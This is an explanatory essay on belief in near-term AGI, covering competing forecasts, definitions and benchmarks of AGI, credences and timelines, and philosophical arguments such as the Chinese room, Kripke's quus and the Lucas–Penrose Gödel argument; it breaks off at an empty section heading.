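# Belief in near-term AGI: what it rests on, why the evidence is disputed, and how people change their minds

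## What it means to believe that AGI is near

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual tasks. Today's AI systems far outdo people at some tasks and do badly at others that people find easy. Researchers disagree about whether AI will close the remaining gaps and, if so, whether that will take a year or several decades. Believing that AGI is near means expecting it within about ten years. Well-informed people disagree firmly about whether it will arrive that soon, often after reading the same evidence.

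For example, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, sent four researchers to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, for 11 weeks. In their November 2026 report, they estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because its own models were helping with the research. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the group that produced *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of runaway progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's estimate as the biggest single reason to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Such a researcher would be an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. The paper also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

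Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely confirmed the METR report, but *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) rejects the forecast that Lifland's group drew from it. METR studied how much AI speeds up AI research. To build AI that beats experts in every field, developers may also need data from outside AI research that takes time to collect, and METR did not measure that step. The report therefore gives people who already expected progress to stall there no reason to change their minds.

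The evidence was also thin. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, and that later in November OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure. Better data would narrow the disagreement but probably not end it, because Lifland and Tadepalli differ over what faster research at a lab implies about everything else.

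### Four claims in one belief

Someone who "believes in AGI" usually accepts four claims together:

- AGI is possible: a machine can have intelligence as general as a person's.
- AGI will come soon.
- Current methods will lead to it, without some invention that nobody has made yet.
- AGI will transform the world, perhaps as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

The claims that AGI will come soon, that it will grow out of current methods and that it will transform the world all require AGI to be possible, but none of the three strictly implies another. If AGI is coming soon, current methods are more likely to be enough, since a replacement would need time to mature. But a forecaster can also think that current methods fall short and expect the missing pieces to be found in time.

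Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, seems to think that AGI is close but that today's models are not enough as they stand. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that he expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. He also lists problems that researchers must solve first, including memory, unreliable reasoning, and continual learning, which means keeping new knowledge and skills gained in use without a separate round of training.

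Joscha Bach, a pioneer of AGI research, accepts the possibility but has a deeper objection to how current systems are built. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet or use vast computing power to answer a simple question. It would be more compact than a person and have read less, yet learn and reason better. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mainly disputes the dates. It grants that current AI is impressive, but cites data from inside OpenAI and Google in which models handle much shorter tasks in real work than the popular forecasts predict.

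The claim about transformation needs separate support too. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes the view that AI will soon automate AI research from the view that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human experts). The METR report moved Davidson strongly toward expecting early automation, but only moderately toward expecting that acceleration.

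A capability can exist for years before it changes much. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, distinguish between when a capable system first exists, when it is widely used, and when it has measurable effects on society. By their account, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. After American manufacturers began to adopt electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across the sector. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the old delays may be a poor guide.

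Hanna and Bender (2025) argue in *The Myth of AGI* that the term "AGI" has no precise meaning, doesn't refer to any particular technology that is about to arrive, and mainly serves the people raising money to build it. If they are right, the question of how soon AGI will arrive has no answer. They are certainly right that the term's meaning has shifted.

### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article about automated arms production and the risks of technology, but hardly anyone noticed. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, describes how others came up with the phrase again. In 2001, several researchers were planning a book about machines with the full breadth of human intelligence. They could not call this "artificial intelligence" because people were already using that name for chess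 programs and spam filters. Shane Legg, who had just finished a master's degree and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested adding the word "general", and the group settled on the name in 2002. Around 2005, Gubrud surprised participants in an online discussion by pointing out his earlier use.

For years, only a small group on the edge of the field used the term AGI. Ben Goertzel, who wanted it for the book's title, told Musser that in the 1990s people considered anyone who talked about real thinking machines a "nutcase". Goertzel's early definition required a degree of self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was built. Later definitions mostly replaced self-understanding with measurable performance, as the essay *agi (disambiguation)* recounts. OpenAI wrote AGI into its charter in 2018, and a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied the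 term to $100 billion in profit. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported that the company's new statement of principles gave AGI less prominence.

### The main definitions

Four definitions matter most for arguments about dates. OpenAI's charter contains one. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wrote another, for intelligence in general. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom wrote a definition of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which surveys of experts often ask about. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes the newest.

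| Source | Exact wording | What one would measure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Paid work |
| Legg and Hutter, from *agi (disambiguation)* | "an agent’s ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" | Success in many different settings |
| Müller and Bostrom, from Sarma and colleagues | "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" | Whole occupations |
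| Hendrycks and colleagues | "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" | Ten mental abilities |

OpenAI's wording requires autonomy but doesn't specify which work counts or how much of it is "most". Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't mention humans. Their mathematical version adds up how well an agent does in every environment a computer could simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones. Nobody can compute that sum, so any real test only samples it, and the formula sets no threshold for calling an agent "general".

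The survey term compares machines with a typical human, but a typical human cannot do most professions, which is why employers hire specialists, as *Do we already have AGI?* observes. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) therefore compares AI with people who are skilled at the task. A "competent" AGI beats half of them and an "expert" one beats 90%. Later surveys kept the name HLMI but gave it a stricter meaning, machines that outperform humans at every task. Definitions matter to forecasts, since the median dates researchers gave in one survey for HLMI and for the full automation of labour were 69 years apart.

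Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a definition of AGI that a tester could score. They started from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists based on a century of test results, and took ten abilities from it, including general knowledge, reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed. Each counts for 10% of the total, and 100% means AGI. They scored GPT-4 (2023) at 27% and GPT-5 (2025) at 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero in long-term memory storage. Researchers call such an uneven profile jaggedness. The test leaves out physical skills and specialised professional know-how, and the paper says it is about "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". A system could therefore score 100% and still be unable to do most jobs. A system could also do most paid work well but score below 100% because it could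 not form lasting memories.

### How current models work, and how close one of them is

Companies build today's leading models in stages. In pretraining, a neural network (a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values) processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict the next word. Doing this well requires grammar and considerable knowledge about the world. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, often ones where a computer can check the answer, and the training process adjusts the network to make successful behaviour more likely. Finally, developers make the model an agent by connecting it to software that gives it a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment. The agent acts, observes the result and acts again until it finishes or gives up. Developers have improved models largely by scaling, which means using more computing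 power, data and training. By the end of 2026 the best models are superhuman at mathematics, according to Mother Jones, and in November one of Anthropic's mathematicians announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem in the field, made with Claude. Models are also very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and agents can work on some projects for days. They still make basic logical mistakes, lose track of details in long tasks and do not automatically update what they know when they encounter new information.

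OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model as the start of the AGI era. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed. The most relevant test under Legg and Hutter's definition is probably ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar game-like environments where the player must discover the goal and the rules without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the test's standard software and 99.9% with a setup that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. In the second setup, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. Even the higher score is limited evidence that Astra is close to AGI, because the environments are closed and predictable, as the organisers told Live Science for *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. They therefore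 cover only a small part of the "wide range" in the definition.

Astra is further away on paid work. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks that run across several applications. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to people. Astra averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, still did not meet the employee standard. Epoch AI is only one small organisation, and its work may not resemble most work in the economy.

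The survey definition covers entire professions, so reliability matters more. Huxiu reports that Astra can work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. Most occupations require a higher success rate than 80% from a typical worker.

The paper by Hendrycks and colleagues reports scores on the ten-ability test only up to GPT-5. The scoring method still gives some indication about later models, since a model with full marks in nine abilities and none in long-term memory storage would get 90%, and so would not be AGI however good its mathematics. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) judges the models of 2025 "not yet" AGI for this reason, because the definition requires parity across the full profile. It also finds that the definition does not settle whether performance that depends on prompting is enough, which could decide the result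 for a model that "remembers" by rereading its own notes.

Agreeing on a definition of AGI would remove only some of the dispute about dates. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, reach very different conclusions.

### Credences and timelines

It helps to state those conclusions as probabilities. A credence is how strongly a person believes a claim, stated as a probability. A timeline is a person's spread of credence over the dates at which some stated milestone might be reached. The milestone has to come with it, and *Quickly, There’s No Time* accordingly puts the question "Time until what?" before any dates. Here is an invented timeline for AGI, as someone might give it in December 2026:

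| Arrival of AGI | Credence | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 22% | 22% |
| 2028 | 15% | 37% |
| 2029 | 14% | 51% |
| 2030 | 10% | 61% |
| 2031–2036 | 18% | 79% |
| 2037–2060 | 11% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | 100% |

The mode is the year the forecaster thinks most likely, here 2027. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives AGI even odds of having arrived. It falls in 2029, when the running total passes 50%. Timelines often have this lopsided shape, because AGI cannot arrive earlier than now but could take many decades. The forecast has no average date, because it gives some probability to AGI never arriving, and this is one reason forecasters prefer medians.

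Mixing up these numbers causes much confusion. The person in the example can truthfully call 2027 the likeliest year for AGI and also give a 78% chance that it won't arrive that year. Among real forecasts, Lifland's group thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance somewhat under 50%, but says it would be surprising if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. That implies a median in 2028, so the two positions may be no more than a year apart.

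Tadepalli's disagreement with Lifland is larger, but doubt about AGI in 2027 applies only to that year. The person in the table would also call AGI in 2027 unlikely, while giving a 79% chance that it arrives by the end of 2036.

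## Technological and metaphysical premises told apart

A forecast such as "AGI by 2036" combines claims of different kinds. Some are about what engineers can build and how soon, and others are about what intelligence is. Written out in full, the argument for near-term AGI has six premises:

1. Human intelligence is the work of a physical process.
2. A computer can do what that process does.
3. A system that performs as people do counts as intelligent.
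4. Methods that researchers already know, or will soon find, are enough to build such a system.
5. Computing power, data, energy and money will be available in time.
6. Nothing will stop the effort.

If all six premises are true, AGI will arrive within about ten years. Premises 1 to 3 are metaphysical, meaning they concern the nature of mind, and support the claim that AGI is possible. Premises 4 to 6 are technological and support the timeline.

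People who expect AGI soon often leave the metaphysical premises unstated. Masley, however, names two in *Ideas from philosophy I use to think about AI*: physicalism (roughly, premise 1 applied to everything) and functionalism, the view that whether a system has a mind depends on how it works, not on what it is made of.

Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1 alone. The Church-Turing thesis holds that a computer can carry out any calculation a person could do by following a fixed procedure, but the brain may not work by following procedures. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that the step from "the brain is physical" to "a computer can do it" depends on a different claim, the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a computer can simulate any physical process. Premise 2 does not, however, require the mind to be a computer program. *Symbol grounding in computational systems*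 (2025) points out that a computer can model a hurricane even though the hurricane is not a computational system.

Premises 1 and 2 are the usual reason for thinking AGI possible, but a forecaster could expect AGI without accepting them. Engineers might match human performance by a method quite unlike the brain's, just as aircraft fly without flapping their wings. Someone who thinks the human mind is partly non-physical could therefore still expect AGI.

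### Chalmers's argument of 2010

The best-known argument of this form is about superintelligence. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argues that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, soon afterwards AI more intelligent than any human, and soon after that AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent beings from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention.

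Only the first step concerns AGI. Chalmers's main support for it is that the brain is a machine, that people will become able to emulate it (simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves), and that such an emulation would be AI. The two arguments line up as follows:

| Premise for near-term AGI | Kind | Closest claim in Chalmers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intelligence is a physical process | Metaphysical | The brain is a machine |
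| 2. A computer can do the same | Metaphysical | Simulation can copy physical processes as closely as one likes |
| 3. Performance counts as intelligence | Metaphysical | Behaviour alone measures intelligence |
| 4. Methods suffice | Technological | People will be able to emulate a brain, or to reach AI through machine learning or artificial evolution |
| 5. Resources arrive in time | Technological | Resource limits are a possible defeater |
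| 6. Nothing stops the effort | Technological | "Absent defeaters" |

Chalmers does not assert premise 6. His conclusion is conditional, and he thinks the most likely obstacle is that people, or the AI systems themselves, will decide not to continue. Anyone who predicts a date has to assume that this won't happen.

Chalmers also allows much more time than believers in near-term AGI do, since he lets "before long" mean "within centuries". He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. It is fairly easy to believe that someone will find the methods and the money within centuries. Shortening the period to ten years means those premises need much more support, but it doesn't change how much support the metaphysical premises need.

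Chalmers also has a reply to the physicist Roger Penrose that near-term forecasters mostly can't use. Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that even if he is right, people could build a machine that uses the same processes, since nothing in Chalmers's argument requires AI to be a computer. AGI would still be possible, but AI companies are spending their money on ordinary digital computers. If those can't produce AGI, developers would need to invent a new kind of machine first, and premise 4 would become much harder to believe.

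### A test for the label

A premise can be classed as technological if an engineering result within the forecast period could make a reasonable person drop it. Premise 4 clearly meets this test, because it would be reasonable to give up on current methods if developers trained much larger models over several years and got almost no improvement. Sarma and colleagues link disagreements of this sort to observable things, such as whether models generalise reliably at the next level of computing power and what fraction of AI research is done by AI systems. Premise 5 also meets the test, since a lasting shortage of chips or electricity would undermine it. Premise 6 meets it only if the test also counts publicly visible events that are not engineering results, such as a ban or a war.

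None of this would refute premises 1 to 3. If there is no AGI by 2036, a person can still believe that a computer could do what a brain does, and blame the methods or the funding.

However, building AGI could refute the denial of premise 2, even though failing to build it cannot refute premise 2 itself. If computers did everything that people do, in every setting, for years, it would be very hard to keep believing that no computer can. Such machines would not settle premise 3, because a person could still deny that they were intelligent.

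Some popular claims are harder to classify, such as "intelligence is one quantity that can be increased without limit". As it stands, this claim is metaphysical. No finite run of results could establish "without limit", and Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics set some limit. Even whether intelligence grows explosively depends partly on the scale used to measure it. A quantity that multiplies tenfold with each generation rises in equal steps on a logarithmic scale, and no experiment can show which scale is right for intelligence.

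But hardly anyone needs a claim that strong. Chalmers restates his argument without any single measure of intelligence. His restated version requires only that some particular ability, such as programming, helps a system build successors with more of that ability, and that other abilities people care about rise along with it. If each generation of AI improves on the last by 10%, the ability exceeds 100 times its starting level after 49 generations. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never gets past about 21%. Engineers could tell these cases apart by measuring successive systems, so the restated claim is technological.

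The claim that language models do not understand can be technological or metaphysical, depending on what it means. It may mean that models lack abilities that understanding brings, such as drawing the right conclusion in an unfamiliar case, which researchers can test. It may also be a claim about what happens inside the model. *Against Coercion* (2026) takes the functionalist view that mental states are whatever plays the right causal role in a system. It argues that critics who dismiss models as mere next-word predictors confuse what developers trained a network to do with the mechanism it uses to do it. To find out whether a model thinks, researchers would have to evaluate the network's actual reasoning capacities, which is a difficult but empirical task.

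A third meaning is that a machine could match a person and still understand nothing. *AGI as Second Being* (2025) defends a view close to this, arguing that of two systems that behave identically, only one may have coherent reasons and a stable identity, while the other just parrots. This objection works best against people who look only at behaviour. A functionalist of the kind in *Against Coercion* would also compare the internal workings, and could agree that a giant table of stored answers understands nothing. The claim becomes purely metaphysical only if someone maintains it after both the behaviour and the internal workings match. People who argue about whether chatbots "really understand" often don't specify which meaning they intend, so they can't say what evidence would count.

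The claim that "the brain does about so many operations per second" depends on what one chooses to count as an operation. The brain has tens of billions of neurons, but Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, note that a full quantum description would have to cover roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles. Which level matters for intelligence depends partly on what intelligence is. The claim also suggests that the brain is itself a computer, which, as the hurricane example shows, should not be assumed.

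Forecasters can avoid this problem by estimating how much computing power AGI would need, whatever the brain is doing. That estimate is technological, because a system that reached human level with a thousandth of the estimated amount would refute it. It may still be of little help in predicting dates. Chalmers thought in 2010 that the main bottleneck was finding the right algorithms, and that hardware trends were therefore a poor guide. One forecast he lists, made in 1996 by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, extrapolated hardware trends to predict a singularity by 2021. Yudkowsky dropped it long before then.

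### Defining AGI by what it does

Premise 3 is the easiest to avoid, because a person who defines AGI by what it does can forecast it without any view about minds. Chalmers stipulates that intelligence means behaviour, including how a system would behave in situations that have not come up. He reasons that machines that produced superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious or "truly" intelligent. OpenAI's charter and the expert surveys also define their milestones by the work that machines can do.

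Without premise 3, the forecast doesn't imply anything about whether AGI would understand, feel or deserve moral consideration. Someone who goes from "AGI by 2030" to "new minds by 2030" is assuming premise 3 again without saying so.

Performance can also be a poor guide to ability. *Physical AI* (2026) draws on the AI researcher François Chollet's definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. The measure accounts for what was built into the system, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise. A model that learned chemistry from millions of examples and a student who learned it from one textbook might get the same exam mark, but on Chollet's definition the student is far more intelligent. Employers trust a student's exam mark because people who pass can usually handle related problems that the exam left out, but they would need separate evidence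 that a machine can do the same.

Defining AGI by performance therefore removes a philosophical question. It leaves a practical one that engineers can work on, which is whether success on the tests carries over to everything else.

### Premises about the history of technology

Premise 4 is about methods that researchers "will soon find". Nobody can inspect a method that does not exist yet, so a forecaster must rely on a view of how quickly inventions usually arrive. Such views form a third class, historical premises, which are claims about how technology develops over time.

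Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, give these premises the leading role. They argue that the debate over whether AGI will transform society is mainly a disagreement about the history and future of technological change, and only secondarily about AI systems. In their account, every position rests on answers to three questions, and science can prove none of the answers:

- Is a non-biological intelligence possible, and could people tell if they had built one?
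- Over what span of time can anyone sensibly predict technology?
- Will technological growth be exponential, steady or stagnant?

The question about non-biological intelligence belongs with premises 1 to 3. The other two are historical. On growth, Fisher and Severini describe a race between innovations and bottlenecks, in which progress accelerates if innovations outpace bottlenecks and stagnates if they don't. The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a case for acceleration, arguing that each technology levels off but a steeper one follows it, which makes the overall path exponential. On the side of bottlenecks, economists have estimated that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years.

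Kurzweil's long dispute with the forecaster Theodore Modis shows why such arguments drag on. Modis thinks that Kurzweil's exponentials are the early parts of S-curves, which rise quickly and then flatten. Early on, the two shapes are almost the same. An S-curve with ceiling *L*, growth rate *k* and midpoint *m* has the formula

*L* / (1 + e<sup>−*k*(*t* − *m*)</sup>)

and long before the midpoint this is very close to the exponential *L* e<sup>*k*(*t* − *m*)</sup>. When the S-curve has reached 5% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is at 5.3%. At the midpoint, the S-curve is at 50% and the exponential at 100%. With noisy data, people may be unable to tell which curve they are on until growth has visibly slowed.

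Measurement can still refute a historical claim once somebody attaches a number to it. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72% of the population. Fisher and Severini report that the figure for the United States is now about 92% and still rising. This refutes the predicted ceiling but does not show whether technology as a whole follows S-curves.

A bet about AI tests their argument better. In late 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about how AI would progress. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress, while Yudkowsky thought the future was harder to predict. They looked for a prediction they disagreed on and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would be capable of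 a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced models that had solved five of the six problems, enough for gold, and Christiano conceded.

Christiano had written in advance that if he lost, he might raise his estimated chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he warned that the result would reveal little about deep facts about intelligence, or about whether extrapolating trends works, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Specialists learned even less from the medals when they came. Epoch AI judged in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any AI had solved.

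The bet counts against the strong version of Fisher and Severini's thesis, because a disagreement about the course of technology produced a dated prediction, and the loser had reason to change his forecasts. The bet fits a weaker version quite well, since neither man's general picture of progress depended on one medal.

Larger-scale evidence is also mixed. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared optimists with pessimists to find root disagreements, those that would remain if the others were resolved. On existential risk, 40.1% of the root disagreements were about causes, 25.7% were about forecasts, and only 19.0% were about present facts. On jobs, 47.8% were about forecasts, and the central question was whether AI will create new work to replace the old,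 as technology has historically done.

The findings on jobs support Fisher and Severini's emphasis on history. But Koçak and colleagues expect evidence to narrow disputes about causes and forecasts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the important questions can't be settled by proof. Their study covers the risks of AI rather than the date of AGI, and their categories don't separate metaphysical claims from other claims. It therefore can't show how much of the disagreement about timelines is philosophical.

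Fisher and Severini also ask too much of people who expect AGI soon, holding that they must defend both exponential progress in technology and a historical process that stays much the same over the long term. Kurzweil does have to defend both, since he traces a single law of acceleration back to the Big Bang. Someone forecasting AGI by 2036 only has to defend the claim that progress in one field will continue for ten years, and can remain agnostic about the rest of history.

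### Why benchmark scores leave some disputes untouched

Two people can be equally sceptical of near-term AGI and still respond to different evidence. In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) gives AGI less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of arriving before the end of 2032. Bouchard argues that general intelligence requires quick and efficient learning, whereas current systems learn very slowly, and that scaling them up won't change this. This argument disputes premise 4, and it would lose its main support if a model picked up unfamiliar skills as fast as people do.

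Landgrebe and Smith think that no machine will ever achieve AGI. They are strict materialists, so they accept premise 1. They reject premise 2 because they think nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a system as complex as a human being in a changing environment. They allow that a computer could run such a model if somebody had one, so their position can look like doubt about methods. But their claim is broader than Bouchard's, which rules out AGI only by particular methods, and no result before 2036 could refute it except AGI itself.

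Benchmark results do not affect the argument that AGI is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith treat a benchmark as a fixed sample of tasks, so a high score shows only that a model does well on tasks of that kind. They apply the same rule to evidence in their favour. OpenAI audited 138 problems from a popular programming benchmark that a strong model kept failing, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that the benchmark cannot establish general ability, but they acknowledge that its flaws don't show that AGI is impossible.

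GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 gives someone who shares Bouchard's objection a reason to reconsider. But Landgrebe and Smith can answer that every game is a small closed world, where they would expect a computer to succeed. A higher score would not weaken that answer.

Landgrebe and Smith do make one testable prediction. They expect that tests with constantly renewed material, kept out of training, will show that models cannot cope with anything absent from their training data. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude already counts heavily against this, because no training data contained a proof. But they could give up the prediction and keep the underlying claim about complex systems. To settle that claim, they and their opponents would have to argue about how good a model of a person has to be, and whether anyone could ever build one.

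## Whether a computer can have general intelligence, and whether performance shows it

Philosophers object to the idea of machine intelligence in two ways. Some argue that no computer will ever perform as people do. Others accept that a computer might, but deny that this would make it intelligent. Only the first objection is a reason to change a forecast of what machines will do.

### Functionalism and its neighbours

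Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it, how it interacts with other mental states, and what behaviour it leads to. Thirst, for example, is roughly the state that lack of water produces and that makes someone drink from a glass they believe contains water. This definition doesn't mention neurons. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that this was a strength, because an octopus presumably feels pain although its brain is built very differently from a human one. If different materials can support the same mental state, silicon might too.

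Functionalism is easy to confuse with behaviourism and computationalism. Behaviourists care only about outward behaviour. Computationalists are functionalists who also claim that the causal roles are computations. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025) traces this idea to the mid-20th century and to work by Putnam, Jerry Fodor and others.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, repeats an old thought experiment that shows why the difference between behaviourism and functionalism matters. Imagine a table that lists a good reply to every possible typed conversation. A machine that looked up its replies there would pass any typed test, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table could never exist, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>400</sup> sequences of 100 words, and the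 observable universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. But the example refutes behaviourism, because it shows that giving the right outputs does not by definition make something intelligent. Functionalists can accept that the machine isn't intelligent, since nothing it does between the question and the answer plays the role of reasoning.

### The Chinese room

John Searle's paper "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) contains the best-known argument against functionalism. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out the characters that the rulebook prescribes, and passes them back. The rulebook is so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. Searle later set out the argument in steps:

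1. Programs are purely formal. They work on symbols by their shape (syntax).
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about things (semantics).
3. Syntax is not enough for semantics.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough for having a mind.

The most common reply is that the man is only one part of a larger system, as a processor is one part of a computer, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, which would make him the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand a word. Defenders of the reply say his ignorance doesn't settle the matter. The memorised system could discuss the plot of a Chinese novel that the man couldn't describe in English, so there may be two sets of mental states in one head. Searle thought this absurd, but step 3 depends heavily on that reaction, and people who don't share it have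 little reason to accept the argument.

Another reply is that symbols get their meaning from their connections to the world. One commenter on The Hinternet, an online magazine, argues that a language model's words connect to reality through human usage. Another responds that those words are no more connected to reality than the words autocomplete suggests. Searle had already considered adding a camera to the room, and objected that a camera would only give the man more symbols.

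Critics of AI often argue that a simulation is not the real thing, since a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that simulating a process can produce the real thing when the process consists of handling information. For example, a computer that simulates adding two numbers seems to have added them. Rapaport argues that thinking is also a process of this kind.

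None of this affects forecasts of performance, because Searle assumes perfect performance. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a machine, but he denied that running a program could make a machine think.

### The Aristotelian argument

Edward Feser, a philosopher in the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas, would deny that the computer has really added any numbers. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), he takes intelligence to be the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions, and reason from one proposition to another. Elsewhere he defends an argument, from James Ross's paper "Immaterial Aspects of Thought" (1992), that no physical process could do this. The paper uses an example by the philosopher Saul Kripke.

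Kripke invented an operation called "quus". It gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. A calculator that has handled only smaller numbers has behaved exactly as if it were adding and exactly as if it were "quadding". Ross's argument runs as follows:

1. Some thoughts have a determinate content. A person who adds is definitely adding, not quadding.
2. No physical process has a determinate content, because everything it ever does fits many different functions.
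3. Therefore, such thoughts are not physical processes.

Entering larger numbers would not settle what the calculator is doing, because every calculator has a largest number it can handle and eventually breaks. Calling its wrong answers malfunctions requires appealing to what its designers intended. Mind Matters (2019) quotes Feser's view that, apart from those intentions, the currents in a computer have no more meaning than the current in a toaster.

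This argument goes further than Searle's, since it denies that a physical process produces human intelligence. The best reply is that the same doubts may apply to human thought. Kripke's puzzle was originally about people, who also calculate only finitely many sums and make mistakes. If nothing in a person's behaviour or experience determines that she meant addition, step 1 is in doubt. Ross and Feser answer that anyone who argues against step 1 must use real logical inference, which has the determinate content in dispute. Other critics reject step 2, because a circuit's construction may make "it adds" a much better description than "it quadds".

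Philosophers haven't resolved whether a computer can have general intelligence, but forecasters can set the question aside. Feser expects more data and better algorithms to produce more and more convincing simulations of intelligence. Readers of his post asked whether there is any behaviour that computers will never produce. The argument from determinate content doesn't identify one, since a calculator that only simulates addition still gives the right sum.

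### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas did try to identify something that machines can't do, in "Minds, Machines and Gödel" (1961). Penrose later developed the idea in two books. It starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Take a formal system F, meaning a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. If F is consistent and covers basic arithmetic, then there is a sentence G that F cannot prove. G amounts to the claim that F does not prove G, so if F is consistent, G is true. Lucas argued:

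1. If a machine had the mathematical abilities of a human mind, its output would be the theorems of some formal system F.
2. F cannot prove G.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. Therefore, the human can do something that the machine cannot, whichever machine one picks.

Step 3 is the weak point. Mathematicians can prove that if F is consistent, then G is true, but F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, they would have to know that F is consistent. Nobody knows this about a system complex enough to produce everything a human mathematician would say, and such a system may well be inconsistent, since mathematicians sometimes contradict themselves. According to *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019), Alan Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman both worried that arguments of this kind assume human infallibility.

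People may have the same limit. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) notes that if human mathematical reasoning can be modelled as a finite formal system, it too has undecidable statements. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave an informal example soon after Lucas's paper appeared: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction.

Lucas and Penrose argue from Gödel's theorem that machines can't match human performance, so their argument would matter to forecasts if it worked. Even then, it would imply only that a machine couldn't prove certain sentences tied to its own formal system. Turing pointed out in 1947 that the theorem doesn't limit a machine that is allowed to make mistakes. Today's language models make many mistakes, but they have also produced correct solutions to open problems in mathematics.

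### Skill and the body

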